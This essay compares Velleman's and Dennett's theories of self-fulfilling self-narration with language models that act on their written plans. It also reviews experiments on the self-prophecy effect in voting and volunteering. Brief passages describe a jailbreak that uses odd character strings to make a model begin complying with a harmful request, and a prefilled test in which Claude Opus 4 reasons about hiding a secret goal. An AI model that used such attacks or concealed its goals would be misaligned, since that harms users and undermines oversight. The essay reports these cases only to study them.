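# Self-fulfilling self-narration and language models that act on their stated plans

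## What is self-fulfilling self-narration, and why compare it with language models?

Self-narration is a person's or system's running description of its own acts, states and plans. Much of it only reports, but some of it helps bring about what it describes. In an example from J. David Velleman's *The Self as Narrator* (2005), someone putters around the office at the end of the day, finally says "I'm going home", and leaves because saying so was the prompt they needed. A self-description is self-fulfilling when it is true partly because its subject has given or accepted it. Velleman, an American philosopher of action, holds that people make such descriptions come true because they want to act in ways they can make sense of. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, also tend to do what they have written they will do. This resemblance may be deep or superficial,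 and a thought experiment about a robot helps show the difference.

### Gilbert, the robot that tells its own story

The robot comes from *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares a self to a center of gravity. A chair's center of gravity has no mass or color, and we can't find it by taking the chair apart, but it lets us predict when the chair will tip over. We can also move a center of gravity, for example by pouring water out of a pitcher. Dennett calls a center of gravity a theorist's fiction and thinks a self is one too. In his view, a self is the point around which we organize our interpretation of people's behavior, including our own, and looking for it in the brain is a category mistake.

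Dennett argues that a fictional self doesn't need a real self to invent it, even though familiar fictional characters have real authors. He imagines a computer that writes novels, and stipulates that it is not conscious. It prints a novel that begins "Call me Gilbert" and goes on to tell Gilbert's life and adventures. Readers get to know Gilbert just as they get to know Ishmael in *Moby-Dick*, although no self wrote the book.

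Then Dennett puts the computer on wheels and gives it a television eye. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit in the novel by someone who looks like you. When the robot gets locked in a closet, it calls "Help me!", and whoever lets it out gets a note: "Thank you. Love, Gilbert." The novel has become a fairly accurate autobiography. Dennett still holds that the computer doesn't know what it is doing, and he says the same of your brain.

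In this version, people act first and tell the story afterward. Dennett similarly thinks that we find ourselves doing all sorts of things and then describe them as favorably as we can. Part of the support comes from Michael Gazzaniga's research on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. These patients normally seem as unified as anyone else, which Gazzaniga takes as a sign that everybody's unity is partly an illusion. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) extends the comparison to language models, arguing that if Dennett and Gazzaniga are roughly right, human experience consists partly of the same after-the-fact, partly opaque narration that worries researchers when models write out their reasoning.

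Velleman accepts most of this but changes one thing. A robot smart enough to thank people for letting it out of the closet would also be smart enough to warn them before it went back in. It would say, "I'm going into the closet. Don't lock the door," and then go in. It has a good reason to do what it said, because if it got stuck somewhere else, its helpers would search the wrong place. So the robot can keep its story and its life in agreement either by describing what it does or by doing what it has described.

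One robot might already be rolling toward the closet when it says it is heading there, so its remark describes its movement. Another might go partly because it has said so. The two look exactly alike from the corridor, but Velleman points out that only the second could accurately say "I'm hereby heading for the closet".

Dennett's own essay contains a human example of a story that came before the behavior it described. Some psychotherapists suspected that the patient known as Sybil, whose case history describes many distinct personalities, had invented them with an eager therapist. She then engaged with the world as these new people. Dennett finds the suspicion too skeptical for some patients, though he thinks it probably explains the burst of new characters that typically follows the start of therapy. Velleman is interested in how Sybil acted out the stories. A narration that only described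 what she had already done could not have led her to do this.

### A language model that writes a plan

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a program built around a language model, to fix a bug in code that reads dates. The agent writes a plan to run the tests to see what fails, correct the code, and run the tests again, then carries out those steps in order. Here too, an act matches an earlier statement, but an onlooker can't tell from the match whether the statement led to the act. To get further, we need to know roughly what happens inside such a system.

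A language model takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", after which the model will almost certainly produce "mat". The model's context is all the text it can use at that moment, or, as defined in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's maker Anthropic, the set of tokens included when sampling from the model.

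The model keeps no memory between runs. As Willison explains, the software around it has to replay the entire conversation each time, including the model's own earlier replies. (Providers store some calculations to save money, but these are calculations on that same text.) A plan the agent wrote ten minutes ago can therefore influence its present step only through what is still in the text. The network itself, with whatever habits it learned in training, also carries over from the plan to the act.

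Training has two main phases. In the first, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, articles, computer code and forum discussions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this can require keeping track of what characters know and want, as in a story where David secretly wants the job that Linda has asked him to recommend her for. In the second phase, post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues defend the view that people who use an AI assistant are dealing with something like a character in a story that the model generates. That description closely matches Dennett's machine, which he expected some of his audience to find incredible.

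Many current models also produce written reasoning, working through a problem in text before they reply. An agent can also use tools, which the surrounding software provides as a list of functions, such as one that runs commands on a computer. The model writes a request in a set format, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Willison remarks that this loop is most of what it takes to build a coding agent.

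Some developers deliberately make an agent's stated plan part of the input to its next steps. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes Manus, an agent that needs around 50 tool calls for a typical task. Manus writes a to-do file, then repeatedly rewrites it as it works, ticking off finished items. Rewriting the file moves the plan to the end of the context, where it has more influence on the next step, and Ji credits this with keeping the agent from drifting off its goal. Ji doesn't give a measured comparison of Manus with and without the file, but a builder's experience is some reason to think that the plan influences what the agent does.

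Other evidence should make us more careful. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, Claude Code, describes a written list whose items go from "pending" to "in progress" to "completed". The software now provides the list by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones keep track of multi-step work without it. If a model can get through the steps with no list, then a list that happens to match the steps may not be what produced them. (The newer models may of course still state plans in their reasoning or their messages, so this doesn't show that they could do without stated plans altogether.)

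### Four ways for an act to match a statement

When a language model says something about itself and then acts accordingly, what makes the act match? There are at least four candidates.

One explanation is that the plan and the act have a common cause. Post-training may have left the model with a habit of testing code before changing it. That habit would shape both the plan and the act, and the model would have tested the code even if it had never written the plan. The statement is then like the remark of a robot that was already on its way to the closet. If Marks and colleagues are right that the Assistant's traits largely determine how an AI assistant behaves, we should expect many such matches between plans and acts.

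On the continuation account, a model acts on its stated plan because that is how the text is likely to continue. In the documents that models learn from, people who announce a step presumably often go on to take it, so after "I will run the tests first" the most likely continuation is one in which the tests get run. Models do tend to continue a text in the way it began. Marks and colleagues discuss attacks that use odd strings of characters to make a model open its reply to a harmful request with something like "Sure, here's instructions". They argue that the model then treats the Assistant as a character who is probably complying, and writes the rest to fit. Ji has seen a milder form in Manus, which repeats similar actions when reviewing a batch of 20 résumés because the context is full of them. Neither case suggests that the model is trying to keep its word, and the résumé case doesn't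 involve a statement about what the agent will do.

A third possibility is that a model with a strong tendency to follow instructions also follows the items on its own to-do list, regardless of who wrote them. An item like "Run the tests first" is phrased as an order, and models get many orders. A coding agent usually starts from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see and that can run to hundreds of lines, as Willison notes.

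The last explanation is the intelligibility motive, the wish to act in ways one can make sense of. Velleman uses it to explain why people do what they say they will. If I said I was going home and then started making another pot of coffee, my behavior would puzzle me, and I would rather avoid that. For a model to act on its stated plans for this reason, something in it would have to play the role of that wish. Showing that something does would take more than a record of the model doing what it said.

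More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Someone may already have been about to leave the office, and saying so may still have made them more likely to go. An agent's plan may likewise reflect a habit, read like an instruction, and make one continuation more likely than the others.

### "I will run the tests first" and "I am careful"

A stated plan names an act, so anyone who reads the agent's log can check whether the act took place. A self-characterization, a sentence about what the model is like, what it feels or what it values, is harder to check. "I am careful" fits running the tests, asking before deleting a file and many other actions, and one lapse doesn't refute it. It can shape behavior only through some idea of what a careful agent would do.

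Velleman's robot produces both plans and self-characterizations. It announces its trips to the closet, and it can say "I'm starting to get frightened" when somebody locks it in. Breaking down the door would then make sense as the next event in its story, but backing up its hard disk would not. *Moving Stories* (Ward, 2019) gives a more everyday example, somewhere between a plan and a self-characterization. In the morning I tell myself that I am turning over a new leaf and am now more of a runner than a pub-goer. In the evening I have to choose between a run and the pub, and what I said in the morning counts against the pub, even though I said nothing about this particular evening.

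Models describe themselves in both ways too, sometimes quite wrongly. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending machine business that promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Nothing the model could do would have made either statement true. They also cite reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning appears to get worse when it does. This apparent match between self-description and behavior fits two explanations equally well. Some internal condition could produce both the panicky words and the bad play, or the panicky words in the context could lead the model to play as a panicking character would.

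Experimenters can also supply the self-characterization themselves, as a planted statement written as if the model had said it. In another example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 had to continue reasoning that began with a resolve not to reveal its secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a common goal of dangerous AIs in stories, and reasoned that it could stay helpful while hiding it. Then it gave an ordinary, helpful answer. The model readily took up a self-description it had not started, but the example doesn't show that its conduct changed, because a model with no secret goal would presumably have answered in much the same way.

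### Why the cause matters

If an agent's plan causes its actions, a developer can change the actions by rewriting the plan, but rewriting it will achieve little if a common cause produced both.

The larger question is whether a language model could be an agent. Velleman argues that a robot is an autonomous agent if it acts so as to bear out its own story and chooses the next turn by what would make sense in the story so far. He sets aside whether it is conscious, and grants it as much free will as a human being. In Ward's summary, a system with a drive to make its present acts cohere with its past narration is a genuine agent, though having that drive may not be the only way to become one. Velleman's standard doesn't exclude systems made of silicon, but it does require that their words and acts agree for the right reason. A model doesn't meet it if its words and acts agree only because one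 habit produced both. Such a model is like Dennett's original Gilbert, whose story had no effect on where he went. The continuation account is harder to judge, because on that account the model's earlier words do influence its later act, as they do in Velleman's robot, but the model seems to lack any interest in making sense.

People who study language models already disagree about where their agency lies, if they have any. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one end, the network has alien goals of its own and only playacts the Assistant. At the other, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the character. They also consider the possibility that the story's arc leads the Assistant to outcomes the character never intended. Dennett identifies the self with the character, while Velleman identifies it with the narrator, which composes the story and in doing so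 decides what happens next. For a language model, Velleman's view would shift attention from the Assistant to whatever writes the Assistant's lines.

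## How does a self-description come true on Velleman's account?

A narrator that decides what happens next needs some way to move the body whose story it tells. Velleman provides one by imagining what happens inside the robot as it rolls down the hall. The robot is running several subroutines, small programs that each handle one task, and some of them are competing for control of the wheels. One, Fetch New Batteries, would send the robot to the supply closet. Another, Departmental Service, would send it to the library because a faculty member has asked for a book.

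A narrative module runs alongside them and composes the robot's story. It keeps track of what has happened to the robot and of its inner states, including which subroutines are running and where each would send the robot. The story has to be coherent as a story and agree with the facts. One way the module can make it agree is to push the robot toward doing what the story describes.

That push is small, so a robot that badly needs batteries will head for the closet even if it has just announced a trip to the library. But the push is enough to decide between two nearly equal bids. Velleman adds that a subroutine that could get the robot's speech system to say "I'm on my way to the library" might change the robot's course by doing so.

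### A worked example

Velleman gives no figures, but invented ones make the mechanism easier to follow. Let *a* be the strength of the bid for the closet, *b* the strength of the bid for the library, and *w* the strength of the narrative push, which is added to the bid for whichever place the robot has announced. The robot goes to the place with the higher total.

If the robot says "I'm heading for the closet", it goes there as long as *a* + *w* is greater than *b*. If it says "I'm heading for the library", it goes there as long as *b* + *w* is greater than *a*. Both conditions hold exactly when the gap between *a* and *b* is smaller than *w*.

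| *a* (closet) | *b* (library) | *w* (push) | If it says "closet" | If it says "library" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 8 against 5, goes to the closet | 6 against 7, goes to the library |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 11 against 5, goes to the closet | 9 against 7, goes to the closet |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 against 5, goes to the closet | 6 against 5, goes to the closet |

In the first row, the robot will be right whichever destination it names. In the second, its need for batteries is too strong for its story to override, so it would be wrong if it named the library. The third row is Dennett's original robot, whose story doesn't affect what it does.

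In the first row, a silent robot would go to the closet, since 6 is greater than 5. If the robot says "closet" and goes there, someone who compares it with a silent robot will conclude that the words had no effect, although saying "library" would have sent it to the library. Muting the robot could hide the effect of its words, so we should test whether they steer it by changing what it says. The same applies to a coding agent and its written plan.

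With more than two destinations, an announcement comes true if the bid it names, plus *w*, beats every other bid. This fits what Velleman says about the office worker in *The Self as Narrator*. The worker's reasons for leaving may be so much stronger than their reasons for staying that they will leave whatever they say. But whether they go home, go out for a drink or take a walk may still depend on which they announce. If the pull of the desk is too strong, the worker says "I'm leaving" but stays, which Velleman counts as weakness of will.

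### "Hereby"

A robot can accurately say "I'm hereby heading for the closet" only if it goes there partly because it said so. Velleman uses this wording because he thinks a story should give the causes of events, so it should mention the robot's remark when that remark is one of them.

"Hereby" works as it does in "I hereby promise", where saying the words is part of making the promise. When the robot says "I'm hereby heading for the library", it makes two claims: that it is going to the library, and that saying so is helping to send it there. In the first row of the table, both are true. In the second row, the robot says "I'm hereby heading for the closet". It is going to the closet, but the second claim is false because it would have ended up there whatever it said.

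Velleman thinks people make such commitments all the time, usually without using the word. Someone whose hand is hovering over a dish of candy says "No, I won't" because they understand that saying it may stop them. So such a commitment differs from a lucky forecast in that the speaker counts on its effect.

### Epistemic freedom and its limits

In the first row, the robot has what Velleman calls epistemic freedom. It is entitled to predict either trip, because it will take whichever one it predicts. The two predictions contradict each other, and the robot can't work out from the facts about its bids which one to make.

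In *Free Will XV*, a set of lecture notes on Velleman's view, Holton distinguishes two ways a future might be open. It might be causally open, meaning that nothing makes one outcome necessary, or it might be open only in the sense that we could correctly affirm any of several outcomes. The robot needs only the second kind of openness. An engineer with a complete printout of its program might be able to work out that it will say "library", but the robot would still have been right if it had said "closet".

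*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) describes the same gap from the deliberator's point of view. Tamsin is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading, and nothing she believes at that point compels her to decide one way. Several philosophers besides Velleman have used such a gap to explain why our options seem open to us. This explanation shows how a fully determined system could face a real question about what to do, one it can't answer just by looking up the facts. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks freedom requires that Tamsin could have decided otherwise with exactly the same past.

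Epistemic freedom covers only self-descriptions that can make themselves true. A man who believes he is Napoleon may give orders to the hospital staff, but his belief can't make him Napoleon, because being Napoleon depends on having been born in Corsica in 1769. So a self-description can shape behavior without being self-fulfilling. "I am brave" is an intermediate case. Saying it can't change how the speaker behaved in the past, but it may eventually become true if it leads to enough brave acts.

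### Where the push comes from in people

Velleman can stipulate that the robot has a drive to make its story true. For people, he needs a motive with the same effect, and in *The Centered Self* he looks for it in the way we are aware of ourselves.

A cat chasing a mouse is aware, in its way, that it is gaining on the mouse, but it has no idea of being a particular creature. When it sees something waving behind it and realizes that the thing is its own tail, it is no longer puzzled. A person can go on to ask why this creature, the one who sleeps in my bed and answers to my name, is behaving like that. Velleman says that such puzzlement is unpleasant and that we try to avoid it.

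We can make our behavior intelligible by working out afterward why we did something, or by not acting until we know what we would be doing and why. The second way is a shortcut that each of us can use only on our own behavior. I can form an idea of what I am about to do and then do it, but I can't make my neighbor's behavior intelligible by deciding what it will be. The intelligibility motive is the wish that makes this shortcut attractive, and it serves as *w*.

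Velleman found a forerunner in the psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose book *Self-Consistency* came out in 1945. Lecky describes an intelligent student who can't learn to spell despite years of tutoring. The student has accepted that he is a poor speller, and he resists learning because good spelling would clash with his idea of himself. Lecky says the student misspells words for the same reason he refuses to steal. Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerates, since a wish for consistency is unlikely to be the only cause of bad spelling, or even the main one, but he hopes it is one of the causes. Other philosophers mostly found this motive implausible, so he turned to experiments in social psychology.

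The motive also gives the narrator a way to choose when either announcement would be true, as in the first row of the table. Velleman says the module will pick the announcement that better continues the story so far. If neither fits better, it can record more detail, such as which bid is stronger or what else is going on in the hall. Doing so may cause further inner states, which it can also record, until one continuation makes more sense than the other.

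He takes this to be deciding for reasons. The low battery is a reason to go to the closet because going there makes sense given the low battery. Velleman uses causal explanation to say what makes an act make sense, which keeps his account from being circular. It would be circular if an act made sense only because the agent had a reason for it, since a reason is itself a fact that helps the act make sense. The robot knows that one of its subroutines will control whatever it does, so it can look for the act that those subroutines would best explain. People do the same with their desires and beliefs.

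The strongest bid doesn't always offer the best explanation, because explanations can draw on more than the strength of a desire. If it did, the module would always side with the likely winner, and its push would never change anything. In *The Centered Self*, someone explains refusing wine with "I don't drink," which cites a policy, and arriving early with "I'm punctual," which cites a trait. Similarly, a robot whose story so far is about putting the department's requests first could make good sense of a trip to the library, even with its battery bid slightly ahead.

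### Acts that nobody announced

A self-description can also favor an act that it doesn't mention. Velleman's example is the frightened robot in the locked closet, where "fear" is the name of a subroutine that searches for ways out of danger. The subroutine recommends breaking down the door, as one of several ways to escape. Once the robot has reported that the subroutine is running, its narrative module also recommends the sentence "I'm breaking down the door", as one of several ways to continue the story.

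Suppose the bid for breaking down the door is 6, and a subroutine for protecting university property bids 7 for waiting quietly. Without a story, the robot waits. Now suppose it has said that it is frightened. "I'm waiting quietly" would be an odd next line, so the module continues with "I'm breaking down the door" and adds its push of 2 to that bid. The robot then breaks down the door, because that bid now beats waiting by 8 to 7.

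A report of a feeling influences action in two steps. First, it makes one next sentence fit better than another, because the module works to keep its story coherent. Then the module helps to make that sentence true, because it also works to keep the story in line with the facts. A self-characterization is therefore less definite about what comes next than an announcement is, because shouting for help would also have fitted "I'm starting to get frightened."

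A mistaken report could have the same effect. If a faulty sensor had led the robot to call itself frightened when the fear subroutine wasn't running, the module would still have looked for something a frightened robot would do next. Velleman cites experiments in which people seem to act on feelings they wrongly attributed to themselves. Their behavior matches the description, but that doesn't show the description was true when they gave it.

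### Why the character is real

Dennett and Velleman agree that we make ourselves up, but they disagree about whether the result is false. Dennett thinks it is, because the story's hero is supposed to be its author, when the real author is a brain with nobody in charge. He and Nicholas Humphrey compare the brain to a termite colony, which builds elaborate mounds and sends out raiding parties although no termite has a master plan.

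Velleman replies to Dennett by pointing to patients like Sybil, whose posture, gait, handwriting and pursuits reportedly change along with the story they tell. If the brain were only a collection of independent subsystems, one might control the mouth while another controlled the feet, and the patient would tell one personality's story while walking like another. So whatever controls speech and whatever controls movement must respond to each other. Velleman concludes that Dennett's account already includes a kind of central controller, which Dennett hasn't noticed.

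This argument is no stronger than the case reports it relies on. Tighter links among the subsystems might also produce the same agreement without any one of them controlling the others.

Velleman then asks what the hero of the story is like. An agent who says "I'm hereby heading for the library" describes someone who makes up his next step and carries it out because he has made it up. The agent has invented this character, but he also fits the description, since he is making up his own next step and acting on it. This is what Velleman means when he says that "we really are the characters whom we invent." He compares the agent to an improvising actor, except that the actor usually plays somebody else, from motives that aren't the actor's own. The self-narrator's lines express motives he actually has and respond to things that have actually happened.

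*Identity Problems for Narrative Selves* finds the claim paradoxical. If I invent my own character, my story must include the character inventing itself, which narrative theories of the self don't generally assume. The paper recommends the more modest statement that I am the character who gets invented. The objection seems fair against narrative theories in general, but Velleman's does include the self-invention, because the word "hereby" puts the act of narrating into the narrative.

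The same paper also discusses what makes a long narrative a story about one character, given that a novel can use one name for two people. This is less of a problem for Velleman than for Dennett, because Velleman doesn't think a life forms a single story. He thinks we tell ourselves many small, unconnected stories, about eating a meal or scratching an itch. He says the person typing his essay is the same one who cut his finger with a pocketknife in the summer of 1959, but not because any one narrative contains both events. He cares instead about the unity of an agent whose words and acts are under common control at a given time.

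### Making sense and making a good story

When Velleman first wrote about Gilbert, he took a coherent story to be mainly one in which the hero's motives explain his actions. He later decided that this left out what makes something a story. Ward traces this change through Velleman's writings and explains how it alters the theory.

Causal sense, which Ward calls causal-psychological sense, comes from explaining an act by the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and habits. Narrative sense comes from a pattern of feeling in which the beginning of a story arouses an emotion, the middle complicates it, and the end resolves it. A happy ending makes the hero's earlier troubles look like steps toward success, while a tragic one makes them look like an attempt to put off the inevitable. We can feel that a story has ended properly even if its events have no good explanation.

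The act that makes the most causal sense may not make the most narrative sense. Suppose a doctoral student has finished everything but the dissertation and no longer expects it to lead anywhere. Quitting would make causal sense, since it would follow from what the student now wants and believes. But it would leave several years without an ending, even a disappointing one. Ward reports that Velleman uses this to explain why people throw good money after bad, since they are looking for an ending that makes clear what those years were about.

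In 2007 Velleman held that practical reasoning pursues both kinds of sense, and that a person who managed life like a stock portfolio would lack a virtue of human reason. By 2009 he regarded narrative sense as something extra, to some extent optional, and dependent on the other kind. We can enjoy the story of Oedipus without knowing why the prophecy came true, but we couldn't follow it without understanding why Oedipus does what he does in each scene.

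Ward argues that Velleman therefore loses much of what the story version was supposed to provide. Critics had called his theory too intellectual, as if people studied themselves like experimental subjects, and he had hoped they would more easily accept the idea that people are the novelists of their own lives. But if making a good story is separate from making causal sense of oneself, adding the first doesn't answer their objection to the second. Story-making also needs its own justification as part of practical reason. Velleman could identify the agent with a drive toward causal sense because, as he says, people identify themselves with their rationality. It isn't obvious that he could also identify the agent with a drive toward satisfying endings.

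Ward also objects on engineering grounds. We know roughly how to build a creature with competing motives, and even one with motives about its motives, but nobody has a ready-made general drive to act reasonably that could be added to it. Ward therefore proposes to reverse Velleman's order and start from narrative sense.

An infant playing peek-a-boo anticipates the next move and enjoys it when it comes, long before the infant can explain anyone's behavior by beliefs and desires. Suppose a creature likes familiar emotional patterns and also likes to please others. If it grows up among people who tell it stories and explain one another's behavior by beliefs and desires, it will learn those patterns of explanation too. Because it wants to please these people, and they are happier when they can understand it, it will come to want to behave in ways they find intelligible. The drive toward causal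 sense would then develop later, out of the drive toward narrative sense.

Ward's version is easier to imagine building than Velleman's, although Ward leaves its empirical defense for later. It also assumes a community that already explains behavior in the right way, and Ward relies on other people's work to explain how such communities could have started. For the robot in the hall, the dispute affects which announcement the narrative module selects. After two hours of looking for a book, the robot might announce one more trip to the library if the choice is based on narrative sense, or a trip to the closet if it is based on causal sense. Once made, the announcement comes true in the same way on both views.

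### What entitles the agent to the prediction?

All of this assumes that the robot is entitled to believe it is going to the library when it says so. In the first row of the table, nothing it knows beforehand supports that belief. If anything, the stronger bid for the closet is evidence against it.

This is a serious problem for Velleman because he thinks an intention is a belief of this kind. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, gives the definition in three parts. An intention is an expectation that makes itself true, that the agent has because they want it to come true, and that represents itself as an expectation of this sort. The second part excludes the case of an insomniac who believes he won't fall asleep, lies awake because of that belief, and realizes this. His belief fulfills itself, but we wouldn't say he intends to stay awake. Saying so would be much more plausible if he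 held the belief because he wanted to stay awake.

Velleman builds on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who compared "I'm going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk." A listener learns something about the future from both sentences, but it makes sense to ask "How can you tell?" about the first and "Why would you do that?" about the second. The first is based on signs such as a queasy stomach, while the second expresses a state of mind that will bring the walk about. Anscombe took her term for this, practical knowledge, from Thomas Aquinas, who used it for God's knowledge of the creation. God knows what the world is like because it is as God meant it to be. Velleman says his main addition is an account of how people manage something similar, driven by the wish to know what they are doing.

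The philosopher Rae Langton thinks that this makes intention look like faith. *Intention as Faith* (Langton 2004) begins with an example from William James. A climber in the Alps can escape only by making a terrible leap, unlike anything he has tried before. If he is confident, his confidence steadies his feet and he gets across. If he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted, then jumps badly and falls. His confidence goes beyond his evidence, comes from his desire to get across, and helps to make itself true. Langton mostly sets aside the lack of evidence and concentrates on the other two features.

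Holton divides her worries into whether we can form such beliefs and whether we would be right to. He illustrates the first with a square of card in a box. You know that the card will be whatever color you believe it is, but it is still hard to see how you could come to believe that it is red, or that it is blue.

Velleman argues in *The Centered Self* that people are entitled to rely on their expectations about what they will do. A person wants to know what they are doing, and they will know it if they do what they expected. This gives them an incentive to act as they expect, which makes the expectation likely to be true. Because they know that they have this desire, they have good reason to rely on the expectation.

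The robot in the first row shows how this is supposed to work. Before it speaks, it knows that it will go to the library if it says "library" and to the closet if it says "closet", but it doesn't yet know where it will go. Once it says "library", the fact that it has said so is the evidence it lacked. The prediction has no support before the robot makes it, but afterward it is as well supported as any ordinary forecast about a machine whose workings one understands.

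That accounts for the belief once it exists, but it doesn't explain how the robot could arrive at it. The robot has a low battery and a request for a book to go on, while the person with the box has nothing to go on in choosing between red and blue. But these are reasons for going to one place or the other, and Langton's second worry was whether it is right to form a belief in this way. Making sure that one ends up with a true belief is different from finding out what is true. Someone who somehow settled on red would have a true belief about the card without having discovered anything.

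Velleman's defense, as Langton reports it, is that an intention is like a belief in the ways that matter, because it represents something as true and the agent will give it up in the face of evidence against it. A robot in the second row that learned how badly it needed batteries would have to stop predicting a trip to the library. Ordinary wishful thinking doesn't respond to evidence in this way, so the defense distinguishes it from intention. But the defense doesn't quite resolve the worry about the box, where every available belief would pass the same test.

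Langton also considers someone who wrongly thinks that belief in God makes itself true. This person could believe in God because they wanted to, and still count as aiming at the truth. The belief may even be rational if rationality depends only on what goes on in a person's mind, but it is irrational if rationality requires a reliable connection to the truth. Velleman's agents therefore need expectations that reliably fulfill themselves, not just confidence that they do.

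Velleman says that agents can themselves supply the evidence that they will carry out longer-term plans. It makes no sense to buy a plane ticket for next month unless I know that I would use it. By doing today what I decided on yesterday, I give myself grounds for trusting what I decide today about next month. He applies this to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A mind reader offers you a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin that will make you painfully ill but do no lasting harm. You get the money as soon as the mind reader detects the intention, and after that you have no reason to drink. The puzzle is whether you can form the intention if you foresee this.

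Velleman imagines playing the game many times. If you form the intention in the first round, take the money and pour the toxin away, then in the second round you have no grounds for believing that you will drink, so you can't form the intention or collect the money. It is rational, then, to drink in the first round to keep the ability to intend. This explains why people have reason to protect their record of doing what they said. It explains less about the first round, where Velleman simply supposes that the player forms the intention. James's climber is in a first round too. A long record of keeping his resolutions would be evidence that he will try to jump, but not that he will reach the other side.

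Langton also objects that Velleman's account makes agents mistaken about their own aims, not just unaware of them. On that account, when I intend to buy butter, I put it in my basket partly in order to know what I am doing. Velleman compares this aim to avoiding pain as we move about, which guides us without our thinking of it. But if someone asked whether I had been moving so as not to hurt myself, I might say "perhaps so", whereas if they asked whether I had picked up the butter partly to know what I was doing, I would say no.

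The objection has some force, but the worked example suggests that the mistake may be small. I put the butter in the basket mostly because I want to make a cake, just as the robot goes to the closet mostly because it needs batteries. The wish to make sense adds only enough motivation to settle the choice, and people often overlook a minor cause when they explain what they did.

Some philosophers avoid the difficulty by separating the intention from the belief. Michael Bratman, who explains intentions by their role in planning, denies that intending to do something requires believing that one will succeed. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, argues that someone who intends to do something believes that they will do it, but that this belief is no part of the intention.

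Others agree that I know what I am about to do, but deny that this knowledge rests on evidence. If you ask me what I think about a proposal, I usually find out by considering it and making up my mind, not by searching my memory for signs of my opinion. Perhaps I know what I am about to do in the same way, by having decided to do it. This view is closer to how deciding feels, and it doesn't require me to predict my actions from my habits. It has more trouble with a smoker who has sincerely decided to quit nine times, failed each time, and now decides again. She has made up her mind as firmly as anyone can, but her nine failures still seem to bear on whether she knows that she will quit. On Velleman's account they do, because they are evidence that the gap between her craving and her wish to stop is larger than *w*.

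## Do people do what they said because they said it?

Whether the smoker can rely on her decision depends on the size of *w*, which so far is only Velleman's stipulation about a robot. In *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy* (2000), he reviewed several decades of social psychology to show that people have such a push too. He warned that most of the evidence would be indirect, since it came from experiments that put people in odd situations where the motive might show.

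### Predicting a good deed

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When the real request came later, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not.

If everyone who agreed had also predicted it, then out of every 100 people Sherman questioned, about 4 would have agreed anyway, another 27 agreed because he had questioned them, and 18 predicted they would agree but then refused. The 27 resemble the hall robot in the first row of the earlier table, which goes wherever it says it is going, while the 18 resemble the robot whose battery was too low for what it said to affect what it did.

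Sherman called such predictions self-erasing errors. They are too optimistic compared with what other people do, but making them leads people to act more as they predicted. Making a prediction could also discourage people from doing something. For a less admirable behavior, 40% of those who had made a prediction went on to do it, compared with 68% of those who hadn't.

*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) reports Sherman's volunteering figures and a similar experiment on voting. On the evening before the 1984 US presidential election, callers telephoned dormitories at Ohio State University and found 60 students who had registered to vote on campus. They asked each student about the location and opening hours of the polling place, then drew a slip of paper to decide whether to also ask if the student expected to vote.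 All 32 students who were asked said yes. The researchers later checked the county's records. Leaving out four students who said they had voted elsewhere, 87% of the students who were asked voted, against 62% of the rest.

The voting experiment supports Velleman better than his summary of it suggests. He says that people who predict they will vote turn out at a higher rate than average. That alone would prove little, because keen voters would both say they were going to vote and do it. But random slips determined who got the question, and everyone who got it said yes, so keenness can't easily explain the difference in turnout.

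The experiment was small, however, and with a standard correction for small samples, the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a companion experiment on registering to vote, the difference was smaller and clearly not significant. When students said they would vote, the callers also asked them for their most important reason, and giving a reason might have had its own effect.

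Another difficulty is that the slip decided whether a student made a prediction, but not which one, and a larger sample wouldn't have fixed this. Greenwald's team in effect compared a talking robot with a silent one, not a robot that said "closet" with one made to say "library". Being asked the question may have made students more likely to vote, whatever they answered.

### Larger trials

The effect of asking people to predict whether they would vote shrank as researchers tested it on more people. In *The Self-Prophecy Effect*, Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988) describe two trials in Seattle. Asking for predictions made no difference in a 1986 general election, perhaps because about 87% of participants voted anyway. In a quieter primary the next year, with 451 participants, turnout was about 41% among those callers asked for a prediction and 34% among the others. Nearly all of this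 difference came from people who had voted in exactly three of the previous five elections, which the researchers hadn't expected.

In *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, Gerber, Orlich and Smith repeated the Ohio State experiment before a presidential primary in 2000. J-PAL, a research center that summarizes randomized trials, gives the sample as 1,160 registered voters. Some predicted whether they would vote, some gave their most important reason for voting, some did both, and the rest only answered questions about themselves. Neither the prediction nor the reason had a significant effect on turnout, alone or together. According to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, people with middling voting records were no more susceptible than anyone else, so the Seattle pattern didn't reappear either.

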